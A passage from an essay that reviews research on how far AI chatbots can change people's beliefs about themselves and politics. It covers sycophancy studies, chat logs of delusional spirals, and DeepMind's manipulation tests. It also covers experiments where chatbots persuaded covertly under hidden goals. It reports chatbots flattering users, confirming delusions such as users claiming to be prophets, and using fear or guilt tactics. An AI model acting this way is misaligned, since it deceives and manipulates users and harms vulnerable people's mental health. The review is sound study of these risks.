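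When participants rated the statements again a few minutes later, 73% of the altered answers they had accepted were on the opposite side from their original opinion. A week later, 41% still were. These figures exaggerate the effect, because people mostly accepted alterations to opinions they had been less sure of, and those opinions might have drifted anyway. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones, since the software chose at random which to alter. About 10% of the corrected answers had also switched sides after a week, so the share of all altered answers that had switched was

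0.516 × 0.41 + 0.484 × 0.10 ≈ 0.26

or 26%, compared with 12% of unaltered answers. The alteration therefore reversed roughly one extra answer in seven for at least a week. That is close to the 15% for full false memories, but it took a few minutes and didn't require a relative's testimony. On the other hand, a view about homework is a much smaller thing to change than a childhood.

Half of the participants also had to give reasons for each answer, and their opinions moved further. Accepted answers shifted more than corrected ones, by about 17 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale among people who only confirmed their answers and about 26 millimetres among those who also explained them. Strandberg and colleagues replicated the main results with another 232 people. A chatbot might have a similar effect if it asks users to say more about a view they never held.

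Other experiments found weaker effects. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, studied choices between faces. Strandberg and colleagues report that the swaps changed people's preferences at first, but that the change had disappeared a week later. In Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration.

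Telling people about the alterations seems to help a great deal. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked, then changed three of each person's ratings by three points on a ten-point scale. They missed about 41% of these changes. But once the researchers said that some ratings were wrong and asked for the original ones, people gave the altered rating only 3% of the time.

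Grassi and colleagues doubt that people fail to notice when their choices are swapped. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. After learning about the deception, they picked out most of the others from a sheet showing all the pairs, which brought the total to 92%. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures, including many they had said nothing about. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

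The picture sheet is not conclusive, because someone might recognise the photograph they had originally liked without having noticed its absence earlier. The pupil data and the participants' own remarks are better evidence. Together they suggest that people lose track of what they chose far less often than detection rates such as 13% imply. The Swedish follow-up is harder to explain this way, because someone who had privately noticed the alteration would have little reason to mark the altered opinion on a fresh form a week later, except perhaps to look consistent.

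Altered answers can change memories as well as opinions, an effect that resembles blind implantation. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants filled in a questionnaire, saw their answers with some altered, and later answered again from memory. When they had accepted an alteration, their later answer moved towards it 68% of the time, while they changed only 19% of their unaltered answers.

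A limit drawn from memory research is probably too low for small, short-term changes in preferences. But people can check a preference when they encounter the options again. A man who has come to think he likes a certain jam will find out whether he does the next time he eats it. He can't test a belief about a childhood event, or an opinion about who should run the schools, in the same way.

### Descriptions of character

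Most people readily accept a flattering or vague description of their character. In an experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them a supposedly personal description. All 39 were identical, and Forer had taken most of the text from an astrology book. On average, the students rated the description's accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

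Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. It is weaker evidence of persuasion than it seems, because statements such as the claim that a person has some unused abilities are true of nearly everyone. The students were right to accept the statements, but they mistakenly credited the test with insight. That mistake could still help a persuader who then said something false. An AI system could also add true details from a user's earlier conversations, which might make a description more convincing, much as a teacher's name may make an invented event more believable.

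People are less likely to accept a description that conflicts with a firm view of themselves. In experiments in the 1980s, the psychologist William Swann and his colleagues had someone tell people who saw themselves as dominant that they seemed submissive, and people who saw themselves as submissive that they seemed dominant. Participants who had a chance to respond tended to dispute the feedback, and their view of themselves changed little. Talking to a partner who shared that view also protected them from the mistaken feedback.

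Political beliefs, which many people treat as part of who they are, are similarly resistant. In *Neural correlates of maintaining one’s political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, 40 people read arguments against statements they agreed with. Their belief fell by an average of 0.31 points for political statements and 1.28 points for non-political ones. Beliefs about one's own honesty may be just as resistant, but the experiment did not test them.

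Some methods seem to get around this resistance. In *Depolarizing American voters*, researchers altered participants' survey answers to make the participants look more open to the candidate they opposed. Participants came to see themselves as more open-minded, at least for the moment. The suggestion was flattering and appeared to come from their own answers. The researchers note that the result might have been different if they had called participants "wishy-washy" instead.

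Premise 4 may therefore be true when a suggestion contradicts a trait that someone is sure they have, especially if friends and family see the same trait. It is much less plausible for traits that people are unsure about or would like to have. A persuader who tells people they are clever is suggesting something they want to believe, unlike an interviewer who suggests that they once spent a frightening hour in a shop.

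### Chatbots that agree with their users

AI chatbots tend to agree with their users or flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

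Cheng and colleagues then had 800 Americans recall a conflict from their own lives and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a sycophantic chatbot, and the others to one that did not simply take their side. Afterwards, the first group rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the second. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They still rated their chatbot's answers more highly and trusted it more.

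A one-point shift is similar in size to the larger effects in imagination inflation studies, but those mostly left people on the "did not happen" side of the scale. Here the increase was about 25%, so the average must have moved from undecided (roughly 4, the middle of the scale) to leaning towards one's own side (roughly 5).

The comparison is limited because both groups talked to a chatbot, and part of the difference between them may come from the second chatbot making people doubt themselves. The conflicts were real but fairly mild, and nobody outside them knew who was right. Participants gave their ratings straight after the chat, so we don't know whether the effect lasted until they next saw the other person.

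In two experiments with 1,605 people, participants imagined themselves in conflicts from the forum in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Reading a single sycophantic reply raised their sense of being in the right by 2.07 points in one experiment and 1.55 in the other. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had, but this made no significant difference. Labelling advice as AI-generated may therefore do little to protect people from it.

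Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to a belief about one's character in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Across three experiments, 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots, mostly about political topics. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm participants' views in one group and question them in another, and gave it no instructions in a third. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs.

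People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more certain of their opinions and rated themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. The conversations were about subjects such as gun control, so the change in self-image was a side effect of the chatbot's agreement on other matters. A chatbot used to change what people thought of their own intelligence might have a larger effect, at least if they welcomed the change. Participants also tended to see the chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and the one that disagreed as highly biased.

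Agreement can make people overconfident even if every statement the chatbot makes is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A GPT model without special instructions affected them much as one told to offer only examples that fitted their current guess did. The paper argues that even a rational person would be misled if they believed the examples were a fair sample of the truth.

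Suppose a man thinks there is an even chance that he is a gifted leader, and asks a chatbot to look for signs of it in their past conversations. He assumes that each sign is twice as likely to turn up if he is gifted. After five signs, the odds in favour are

1 × 2⁵ = 32 to 1

so he is now 97% sure. But if the chatbot looks only for favourable signs, it would probably have found five in either case, and he should be about as unsure as when he started. He might notice the problem if the chatbot had invented the signs, but all five are real.

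*The echo chamber in your pocket*, an article from the United Nations University, describes a simulation in which even a perfectly rational user could spiral into a false belief while talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Real users are less logical than the simulated one but can be more suspicious. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users complained that its praise had become meaningless because it would validate any position. Others, including some who had struggled with their mental health, found the validation healing. These comments come from people who had already noticed the sycophancy, so they don't show how many users discount flattery. Ratings of bias collected by Rathje and colleagues suggest that many users don't discount it.

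### How often real conversations distort beliefs

These experiments show what sycophantic chatbots can do in a short conversation, but not how often people come away from ordinary use with false beliefs. The best evidence on frequency comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers were from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

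About 0.076% of the conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusional belief. In 0.048%, or roughly 720 conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as saying that Claude had opened their eyes or acting on the belief. Some of these users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most expressed no regret.

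In the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, Claude most often validated something the user already believed and seldom made things up. These beliefs were most commonly about what other people were thinking, but many were about the user's own identity and abilities. In one group of conversations, users said they were prophets or divine beings, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Users who thought they were being followed asked Claude whether they were crazy and treated each confirmation of their suspicions as further proof, although Claude was an unreliable check on their mental condition.

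We can't compare 0.048% with the 15% from implantation studies. The first is a share of conversations, most of which were about subjects such as software, and the second is a share of people whom researchers were trying to mislead. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may have a thousand conversations in a year. If each had an independent 0.048% chance of distorting their beliefs, the chance that at least one would do so is

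1 − 0.99952¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.38

or 38%. The real share is probably far lower, because these conversations are likely to cluster among a small number of users. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of harm were more common when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. But the calculation shows how little a rate per conversation tells us about people.

The 0.048% could also be too low or too high. Sharma and colleagues consider it a lower bound, since a user can adopt a false belief without saying so in the same conversation. But the apparent cases are so rare that even a few false positives per 10,000 conversations could make up a large share of them. In their validation, over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, which is not precise enough to rule this out.

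### Delusions in long conversations

Clinicians define a delusion as a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence. Since 2025, journalists and lawyers have reported many cases of people developing or deepening delusions over weeks or months of talking to a chatbot. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 such people, which contained 391,562 messages. Most of the chats whose model they could identify were with GPT-4o.

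The researchers used an AI model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. The chatbots often rephrased something the user had said, extended it, and told the user that they were unique and that the idea had huge implications. Nine of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, and in four the users thought they had supernatural powers.

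These percentages describe conversations that had already gone badly wrong. Many of the participants came from a support group, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusion. The study therefore can't show what share of people are affected, and neither can the surveys of retractors. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatric records that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health, but it can't show that share either.

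We also can't tell from the logs whether the chatbot caused the delusions. Some people become psychotic every year without talking to a chatbot, and someone whose thoughts are racing may well spend all night typing to one. The influence probably runs both ways. A person with an odd idea seeks out a chatbot that is always available and never disagrees, and the conversations strengthen the idea.

Implantation studies create new beliefs, but most evidence on chatbots concerns beliefs users already held, and strengthening a belief is usually easier than creating one. Some published cases come closer to creating one. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, mention a Canadian recruiter whom ChatGPT convinced in 2025 that he had discovered a groundbreaking mathematical framework. They argue that chatbots draw on familiar stories and cast the user in a role,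 such as the brilliant inventor with an AI assistant. A user who offers only a remark about numbers can therefore be given a new identity from the story.

That is a literary reading of a few transcripts, so it can't show how often this happens, but it suggests how a chatbot could add something new to a person's self-image without proposing it outright. The hypothetical woman who quit her job might likewise start with a vague feeling of regret and end with a complete theory of her character, most of which came from the chatbot.

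Newer models have not removed the problem. *DelusionEval* (2026) had current chatbots reply to 677 conversation excerpts from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals. The chatbots still behaved in ways associated with such spirals. The test is demanding because a chatbot has to break with everything said so far, but users already in a spiral need it to do that. The test measures only what the chatbots wrote, not whether anyone would have believed it.

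There is no rate that could serve as a ceiling, or even an estimate, for beliefs about one's own mental condition. The laboratory limit on false memories has little bearing on these beliefs, because a person can come to believe they are a prophet without remembering anything that didn't happen. The usual checks may also fail together, since a person in a delusional state may feel unusually well and may take a relative's worry or a doctor's diagnosis as part of a plot against them.

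Premise 4 is false as a general claim. The ceiling argument requires every kind of belief to be at least as hard to change as memories, and the evidence suggests that beliefs about one's motives and welcome traits are easier to change. Some other beliefs about oneself are probably as hard to change as memories. For example, a woman whose friends have always known her as cautious may be harder to persuade that she is reckless than that she once got lost in a shop.

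## How far AI conversations change beliefs, and for how long

Premise 5 is that lasting change is no more common than the change researchers first measured. It would be false if beliefs kept shifting after a conversation ended, or if later conversations added to the effect of the first. Researchers have rarely checked how long an AI system's effect on people's beliefs about themselves lasts. They have checked this for beliefs about politics and conspiracy theories, in experiments that also provide the best measurements of how persuasive AI is.

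### Conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, and the model answered that evidence over three rounds. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. The arguments reduced belief by about 20% on average, even among people with entrenched beliefs, and the effect was still there two months later.

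Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the paper's public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The reduction in belief is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students have reproduced the result twice.

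The model could change people's beliefs even when they knew its aim. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers warned some participants that the AI would try to change their minds and presented the conversation to others as a debate. An earlier version, *Just the facts*, which used GPT-4 and 1,297 participants, reports that the effect remained under most such changes. Implanting a memory, by contrast, works only if the participant doesn't know who made up the story.

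According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the debunking model's claims true and none false. The experiment therefore shows that good evidence can weaken a false belief, which is almost the opposite of implanting one.

### Policies and candidates

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion in both directions on 707 political issues. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions about 9 points towards the side it argued for, compared with 6.1 points for reading a 200-word message from the same model.

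Chatbots can also change how people see election candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues report experiments before the 2024 American election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants talked to a model that favoured one of the two leading candidates, and they knew that it would try to persuade them. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues found shifts of about 10 points among people who had favoured the other candidate. The American shift was small, but the effects were larger than those of typical video adverts.

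The American effect may have been smaller because Trump voters had already heard most of the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters were easier to persuade when they knew less about the candidate. If the same holds for people's own lives, it should be harder for a chatbot to mislead someone about last year than about the year they were four, which most people know about mainly from what others have told them.

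### Contests with paid human persuaders

Implantation researchers mostly used student interviewers, so it matters whether an AI system is more persuasive than a person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with human persuaders who could win cash prizes. Each participant discussed a British policy by text with either a model or a person, without being told which. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral subject.

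| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Their coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching helped only slightly, if at all. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers slowed it to human typing speed and limited its messages to human length.

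The models therefore won mainly by writing more. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that all the human persuaders were strangers to the participants, so AI may not have the same advantage over someone the participant knows and trusts. Implantation studies rely on that kind of trust when they attribute the false story to a relative.

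The models were also better than canvassers at raising money. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, people gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than the control group, and after talking to a canvasser they gave about 7 pence more. But a change of opinion poorly predicts what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the kinds of conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most.

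Developers have since released stronger models than any in these experiments, so the figures are not the most that AI could achieve even in a single conversation.

### What makes a conversation more persuasive

The 2025 experiments tested eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. The most effective strategy, giving as much information as possible, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* reports that Lin and colleagues found a model much less persuasive when it was not allowed to use facts.

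Training a system to persuade also made it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would change someone's mind, then had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models, whose weights anyone can download, but only about 0.6 to that of commercial ones. With this method, a small open model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Ordinary commercial training can matter even more, since two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart differed by 3.5 points.

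Personalisation added only about 0.4 points on average, even though the models had received people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some conditions their age, gender and politics. Personal details may matter more for false memories, because naming a real teacher makes it seem that the persuader was there, whereas knowing a listener's age doesn't make an argument about taxes more credible in this way.

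Some of these effects flatten out. The 2025 experiments put the effect of a leading model at 10.6 points and estimated that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it would add 1.59:

effect ≈ 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(increase in computing power)

A hundredfold increase in computing power would raise the effect to about 13.8 points. Adding 10 points through size alone would take roughly two million times as much computing power. Among commercial models, which also differ in their later training, size had no reliable effect.

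Extra claims probably bring diminishing returns too. In the contest with human persuaders, the unrestricted models made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. The extra 25 claims were associated with 4.2 points more persuasion, or about 0.17 points each, roughly half the 2025 figure. The restricted models were also slower, so the comparison is rough, but there must be some limit to how many facts a person can take in during 15 minutes.

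Combining the best model, strategy, training and personalisation would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. These estimates are the closest figures in this research to a measured maximum, and they apply to one conversation with models from early 2025.

An AI system may also lack the facts it needs for this kind of persuasion when the subject is the user's own life. It has far more information than most people about pension policy, but less than the user about the user's childhood. It could make up 37 claims about a holiday in 1994, but many would conflict with what the user remembers. An advantage over debaters therefore may not carry over to implanting memories. The lack of facts is less of an obstacle to suggesting motives, which need only fit what the user has already said.

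### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, down from 78% under other instructions. In the conditions designed for maximum persuasion, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions.

The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims, not the reason the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots in the elections research were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions.

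Participants were bad at noticing false claims. In the contest with human persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. True and false claims were about equally persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories as well as to abandon them. Users' ability to spot falsehoods is therefore a weak safeguard, at least on subjects they know little about.

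### Google DeepMind's manipulation tests

Most of these experiments measured persuasion in general. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested manipulation specifically, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro. The 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States and India. They considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or one between two food supplements. The model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier fund. For one group, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency. For another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards that favoured one side instead of talking to the model.

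In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was not. But the extra tactics often did not change the result. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, perhaps because people noticed them or because the model used them when it was already failing to persuade.

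The model's effect compared with the cards depended heavily on the subject, and was strongest on investments and weakest on health. On health, people who talked to a model that had no manipulative instructions were less likely than people who read the cards to become surer of the favoured supplement. A result for one subject is therefore weak evidence about another, and none of the three subjects was the participant's own life. The researchers name mental health, companionship and romance as areas that still need testing. They debriefed participants straight after the session, so the experiment can't show how long the changes would have lasted.

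### What is left after weeks or months

Most other experiments on AI persuasion also stop at the end of the session, but four of the larger projects described above included a follow-up.

| Experiment | First effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | Belief down by about 20% | Still present after two months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), policies | About 9 points with GPT-4o | 36% to 42% of it left after one month |
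| Lin and colleagues, candidates | 3.9 points among likely Trump voters, about 10 among the other side's voters in Canada and Poland | About a third of the effects left after more than a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |

The third row's follow-up figure comes from a summary of all the election experiments, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the fourth row, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the effect was small but probably not zero. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, and that remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

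Changes in people's opinions about policies seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. About 14% of the shift was left after ten months, whereas losing 60% of the remaining shift every month, as the GPT-4o result might suggest, would have left almost nothing (0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001). The two experiments used different models and issues, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a small part of the change lasts.

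False memories, by contrast, often became more common over time. In Hyman's punch bowl study, for example, more students remembered the false event at each interview. But those students kept hearing about the event and trying to recall it, while nobody continued the argument with participants in the persuasion experiments. The robbery study by Chan and colleagues is a fairer comparison because the chatbot made no further suggestions after the first day. The false memories it induced were still about as common a week later.

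Political opinions may fade faster than false beliefs about one's past because they are contradicted more often. Someone persuaded by a chatbot to support a tax will keep hearing from friends and newspapers that oppose it, while few people will hear anything to contradict a false belief about a childhood event that their family never discusses. If so, the persuasion results may underestimate how long a false belief about one's past would last.

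In one small experiment, the change in people's views had not faded by the follow-up. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a 9-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency on acts the person had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts rated below 5. Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower had fallen from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation, and were 6.8 at the follow-up.

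The abstract describes the effect as growing, but the difference between the last two ratings could easily be chance. The chatbot also always pushed people towards the middle, and people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time even if nobody argues with them, so the ratings might have shifted without any persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but a larger experiment that chose the direction of persuasion at random would be more convincing.

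For a single conversation, then, premise 5 is mostly right about opinions: the first measurement is usually the high point.

### Repeated conversations

Effects that fade can still build up if the conversations come often enough. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 9 points and 40% of any shift is left a month later. With one equally effective conversation every month, the shift just after each one would approach

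9 / (1 − 0.4) = 15 points

With one conversation a week and the same rate of fading, it would approach

9 / (1 − 0.4^(1/4)) ≈ 44 points

The second figure is probably far too high, because the tenth conversation is unlikely to work as well as the first. The person will have heard the best arguments and may be tired of the subject. But the calculation shows that fast fading doesn't by itself rule out a large lasting change.

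*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the longest experiment on repeated contact, which found very little change. In it, 3,160 American voters used a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Eight weeks later, those participants' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations relative to people who used an unmodified chatbot. One openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of the hidden persuasion was growing.

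However, participants received much less persuasion than the title suggests. The chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of them. On average, the subject came up in 3.0 conversations per person when the chatbot was steering people towards the policy and 1.8 when it was steering them away. The researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week, so these were roughly 2% to 4% of the total.

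Brief remarks made in passing seem to be weak as well as rare. If the whole effect came from the 60% of people who saw at least one mention, it would be about 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations among them, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. During the first four weeks, the same researchers also paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

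Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with paid conversations probably overstate the political danger, since few users bring up a given policy. That argument is convincing for basic income but much less so for beliefs about oneself, because someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a marriage or a job raises the subject unprompted, and may do so every day.

Other long studies offer only hints about such users. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed the news with an AI system over a month, and the share of their conversation that expressed agreement with it rose from 23.0% to 28.5%. They may have come to trust the AI more, or it may have been right more often. In *Talk2AI* (2026), Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues had 770 Italians discuss the same subject once a week for four weeks with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or one of two other models.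 These data could help show whether later conversations add to the effects of earlier ones. But 2,644 people had registered, and those who finish such a study may be unusually fond of talking to chatbots.

### Average shifts and shares of people

A 13-point shift in opinion is how far opinions moved on average, while 15% is the share of people who form a full false memory, so the similar numbers don't mean that the two are about equally hard to produce. In the following invented example, 100 people rate from 0 to 100 how far they agree that they were anxious children, then talk to a chatbot that says they were.

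| What happens | Ratings before | Ratings after | Average shift | People who now agree (above 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves slightly | All at 30 | All at 42 | 12 points | 0 |
| A few move far | All at 30 | 20 at 90, 80 at 30 | 12 points | 20 |
| Everyone starts near the middle | All at 45 | All at 57 | 12 points | 100 |

The average is the same each time, but the share of people who end up agreeing could be anything from none to all. Implantation studies are designed to identify people like the 20 in the second row. The persuasion experiments usually report only the average, which doesn't show how many such people there were.

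Some studies do report the share of people who changed sides. In the contest with human persuaders, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. This measure counts someone who moved from 49 to 51 as a convert, so the result sounds much more impressive than 13 points. Velez and colleagues likewise estimate that their open conversation would have changed support for basic income by 21 percentage points, although the average opinion moved by only about half a point on a five-point scale.

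Average changes reported in points may not be comparable across studies. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports that conversations with a manipulative GPT-4o changed people's ratings by an average of 15.7 points. That figure counts movement in either direction, so people who moved away from the model's position raise it, as do people who gave a slightly different answer the second time. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had to combine outcomes as different as attitude change and compliance rates, and found only seven studies to include.

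A better comparison would use the same measure for both. Researchers could ask people to rate their belief in an invented childhood event before and after talking to a chatbot, ask separately whether they remember the event, and publish each person's ratings.

### Two expectations about the limit

Some researchers expect the effects of AI persuasion to stay modest. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that people evolved to be wary of what others tell them, which would put a hard psychological limit on how far anyone can persuade them. They also doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations without being paid. The diminishing returns from larger models and extra claims fit this view, as does the rapid fading of the effects.

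These experiments left out conditions that could produce larger effects. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that people may have more trust in a familiar chatbot that remembers them than in the unfamiliar one used in a typical survey experiment, and that such a chatbot can return to a subject over several weeks. The 2025 team also consider their gains from training a model to persuade a probable lower bound, because their method chose only among replies written under the same strategy. A company or government with more data could presumably achieve larger gains.

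More evidence supports the first view for political opinions. But the flattening appears when researchers add computing power or more claims to a single conversation, which is little evidence about the effect of adding more conversations. In the one long experiment on that question, the topic hardly ever came up. Premise 5 is therefore reasonable for a single argument with a chatbot, but it hasn't been tested for chatbots that people confide in every evening.
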